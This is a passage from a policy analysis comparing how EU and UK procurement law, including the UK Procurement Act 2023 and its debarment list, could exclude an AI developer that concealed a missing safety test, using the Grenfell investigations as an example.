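A final AI Act fine would fit this system particularly well because the Commission's decision could itself establish the breach of law. A developer that objected to the Commission acting as regulator and customer at once could challenge both the fine and the exclusion in the EU's courts.

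### The planned replacement of the directive

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the three procurement directives for national buyers with one regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026) reproduces the Commission's announcement, which also describes a planned online marketplace that would check exclusion grounds automatically. Automatic checks would help with convictions and tax debts, but they could not establish whether a developer's failure to run a test was grave misconduct.

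Some of the pressure to revise the grounds had come from buyers. Sweden's National Agency for Public Procurement (2026) had suggested new wording to the Commission in January. A draft leaked in July would have expanded the grounds, according to *EU public-procurement revamp targets origin, green requirements in draft law* (Pandiello, 2026). The published proposal adds rules for ending contracts or excluding suppliers on security grounds while a contract is running, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. These rules could matter if a developer guarded its model so poorly that a foreign state could tamper with it. A separate cybersecurity proposal would exclude high-risk technology suppliers, according to the Austrian Ministry of Justice's list of pending EU laws.

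The regulation will probably not help buyers before 2029. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and it would apply only two years after it enters into force.

### The UK's Procurement Act

The UK replaced its EU-based rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on February 24, 2025. The Act merged the exclusion rules from four sets of regulations (Welsh Government, 2026). Scotland's devolved authorities still have their own rules.

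A British buyer can exclude a company only if a ground for exclusion applies and the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to occur again. Reform is therefore part of the basic test, as it is in the United States. The buyer considers whether the company took the problem seriously, what it changed and how much time has passed.

*Procurement Act 2023, Schedule 6* (2023) lists the UK's mandatory exclusion grounds, which include convictions for corporate manslaughter, fraud and bribery, as well as serious tax misconduct and cartels. An AI developer would be unlikely to meet any of these grounds unless its safety lapse killed somebody or it committed fraud.

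The optional grounds in *Procurement Act 2023, Schedule 7* (2023) are a much more promising basis for excluding AI developers over safety lapses. They include professional misconduct, which covers dishonesty, impropriety and a serious breach of ethical or professional standards that apply to the supplier, "whether those standards are mandatory or not". No American rule is as helpful for addressing breaches of voluntary commitments.

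The Seoul commitments are the best candidate for such a standard, because the leading developers share them. Marlow would not avoid exclusion by arguing that its own framework is a company policy and not a professional standard, since hiding the missing test was dishonest whatever the framework's status. A developer that openly broke its framework might succeed with that argument.

The British time limit also works better than the EU's against a company that hides its misconduct. A buyer must ignore misconduct once three years have passed since the buyer knew, or reasonably should have known, about it. If Marlow kept its secret for four years, a British buyer could therefore still exclude it.

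Schedule 7 has further grounds that could apply. A buyer can exclude a company that gained an unfair advantage by giving misleading information in a procurement, or one that breached a public contract, if the breach led to termination, damages or a settlement. The contract can be with a foreign authority that the buyer considers equivalent to a British one. If the Pentagon terminated a contract with Marlow for breach over the missing test, a British ministry could rely on that termination to exclude Marlow. A buyer can also exclude a company that performed badly and did not improve when given a proper opportunity.

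The last relevant ground is a threat to national security. Most buyers need a minister's agreement to use it, but government departments need only consult a special unit, according to the Cabinet Office's *The National Security Unit for Procurement*. The wording does not require sabotage or a hostile motive, so it might cover a developer that left a dangerous model unprotected more easily than the American supply chain laws would. Officials would still have to explain why the company, rather than whoever might steal the model, was the threat.

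### The central debarment list

The UK also has a central list of suppliers that buyers must or may exclude. The UK government's *Debarment Review Service (DRS)* explains that officials investigate suppliers and a minister decides whether to list them. Buyers must exclude a company listed on a mandatory ground, with limited exceptions, but may still buy from one listed on a discretionary ground. Professional misconduct is a discretionary ground, so every ministry could keep buying from Marlow if it were listed for that.

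Anyone can refer a company for investigation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Debarment Review Service* (2026) protocol, the officials first consider whether they can investigate, whether they should, and when. They may decline if an investigation could prejudice a court case or if another authority is better placed to act. For example, they might leave an AI developer's case to a regulator.

If the British government investigates a supplier and finds that a ground for exclusion applies and the problem could recur, it then considers other factors, including the cost of finding another supplier, the effect on investment in the UK, diplomatic considerations, and reactions from the press and Parliament. In the United States, the government's dependence on a company is a reason for exceptions to debarment, but the British protocol makes it a reason not to put the company on the debarment list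 at all. The British approach is more candid, but it gives a large AI developer an obvious defense, especially since the government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

A member of Parliament asked whether the government would consider debarring Capita, a large outsourcing company that, according to the question, held more than £3 billion in contracts. The minister replied by emphasizing that Capita was a strategic supplier under close oversight (Ward, 2026, *Capita*). This does not show that Capita deserved debarment, but it suggests that an AI developer that became a strategic supplier could expect a similar response.

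A company has eight working days after notice of a listing to ask a court to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs*. It can also appeal, but only by arguing that the minister made a mistake of law. An AI developer that disagreed only about the quality of its safeguards would have little basis for an appeal.

### The Grenfell investigations

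The government announced its first investigations on February 26, 2025, two days after the act took effect. They concerned seven companies that a public inquiry had criticized over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Building's *Government to launch investigations into companies as part of response* lists the companies as Arconic, Exova, Harley Facades, Kingspan, Rydon Maintenance, Saint-Gobain and Studio E. They included makers of building products, the main contractor and the architect.

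On July 10, the government paused all seven investigations to protect the police's criminal inquiry (McFadden, *Grenfell Tower*, statement to Parliament, 2025). The pause is understandable, but it reveals a gap in the act, which provides no temporary entry on the British list equivalent to an American suspension. Individual buyers can still exclude the companies if they can establish a ground for exclusion.

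Excluding companies over the Grenfell Tower fire may be difficult. Cullen argues in *Grenfell and debarment* that neither the professional misconduct ground nor the poor performance ground applies. The misconduct ground may be wider than she allows, because a buyer can reach its own view without a ruling. But the three-year limit is still a problem, because the inquiry published its final report in September 2024 and the companies could argue that a finding of misconduct based on it must come by September 2027. A conviction for corporate manslaughter would solve this problem by providing a mandatory ground with a new five-year limit.

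The list remained empty on August 3, 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence (2026). Jarvis (2025), in *Contracts*, told Parliament that the government does not routinely comment on investigations, so others may be under way. Seventeen months is also a short time to judge a new system. But the first cases, which involved 72 deaths and a detailed public inquiry, have not yet produced a listing. For now, the list poses little risk to a developer whose missing test harmed nobody, and less than a single buyer that asks about its tests.

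### How the systems compare

| | United States | EU member states | EU institutions | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One agency's suspending and debarring official | Each buyer | The official in charge of the spending, often after a panel's recommendation | Each buyer; a minister controls the central list |
| Does one decision bind all buyers? | Yes, across the executive branch, unless an agency head makes an exception | Generally no | Yes, all EU institutions | Only a listing on a mandatory ground, with limited exceptions |
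| Role of reform | The company must show present responsibility | Sufficient self-cleaning prevents exclusion, unless a final judgment has imposed it | Sufficient remedies can prevent exclusion for misconduct | The buyer or minister must find that the problem is continuing or likely to recur |
| Appeal | Federal courts | National courts or review bodies | EU courts | Courts, but an appeal against listing must show a mistake of law |
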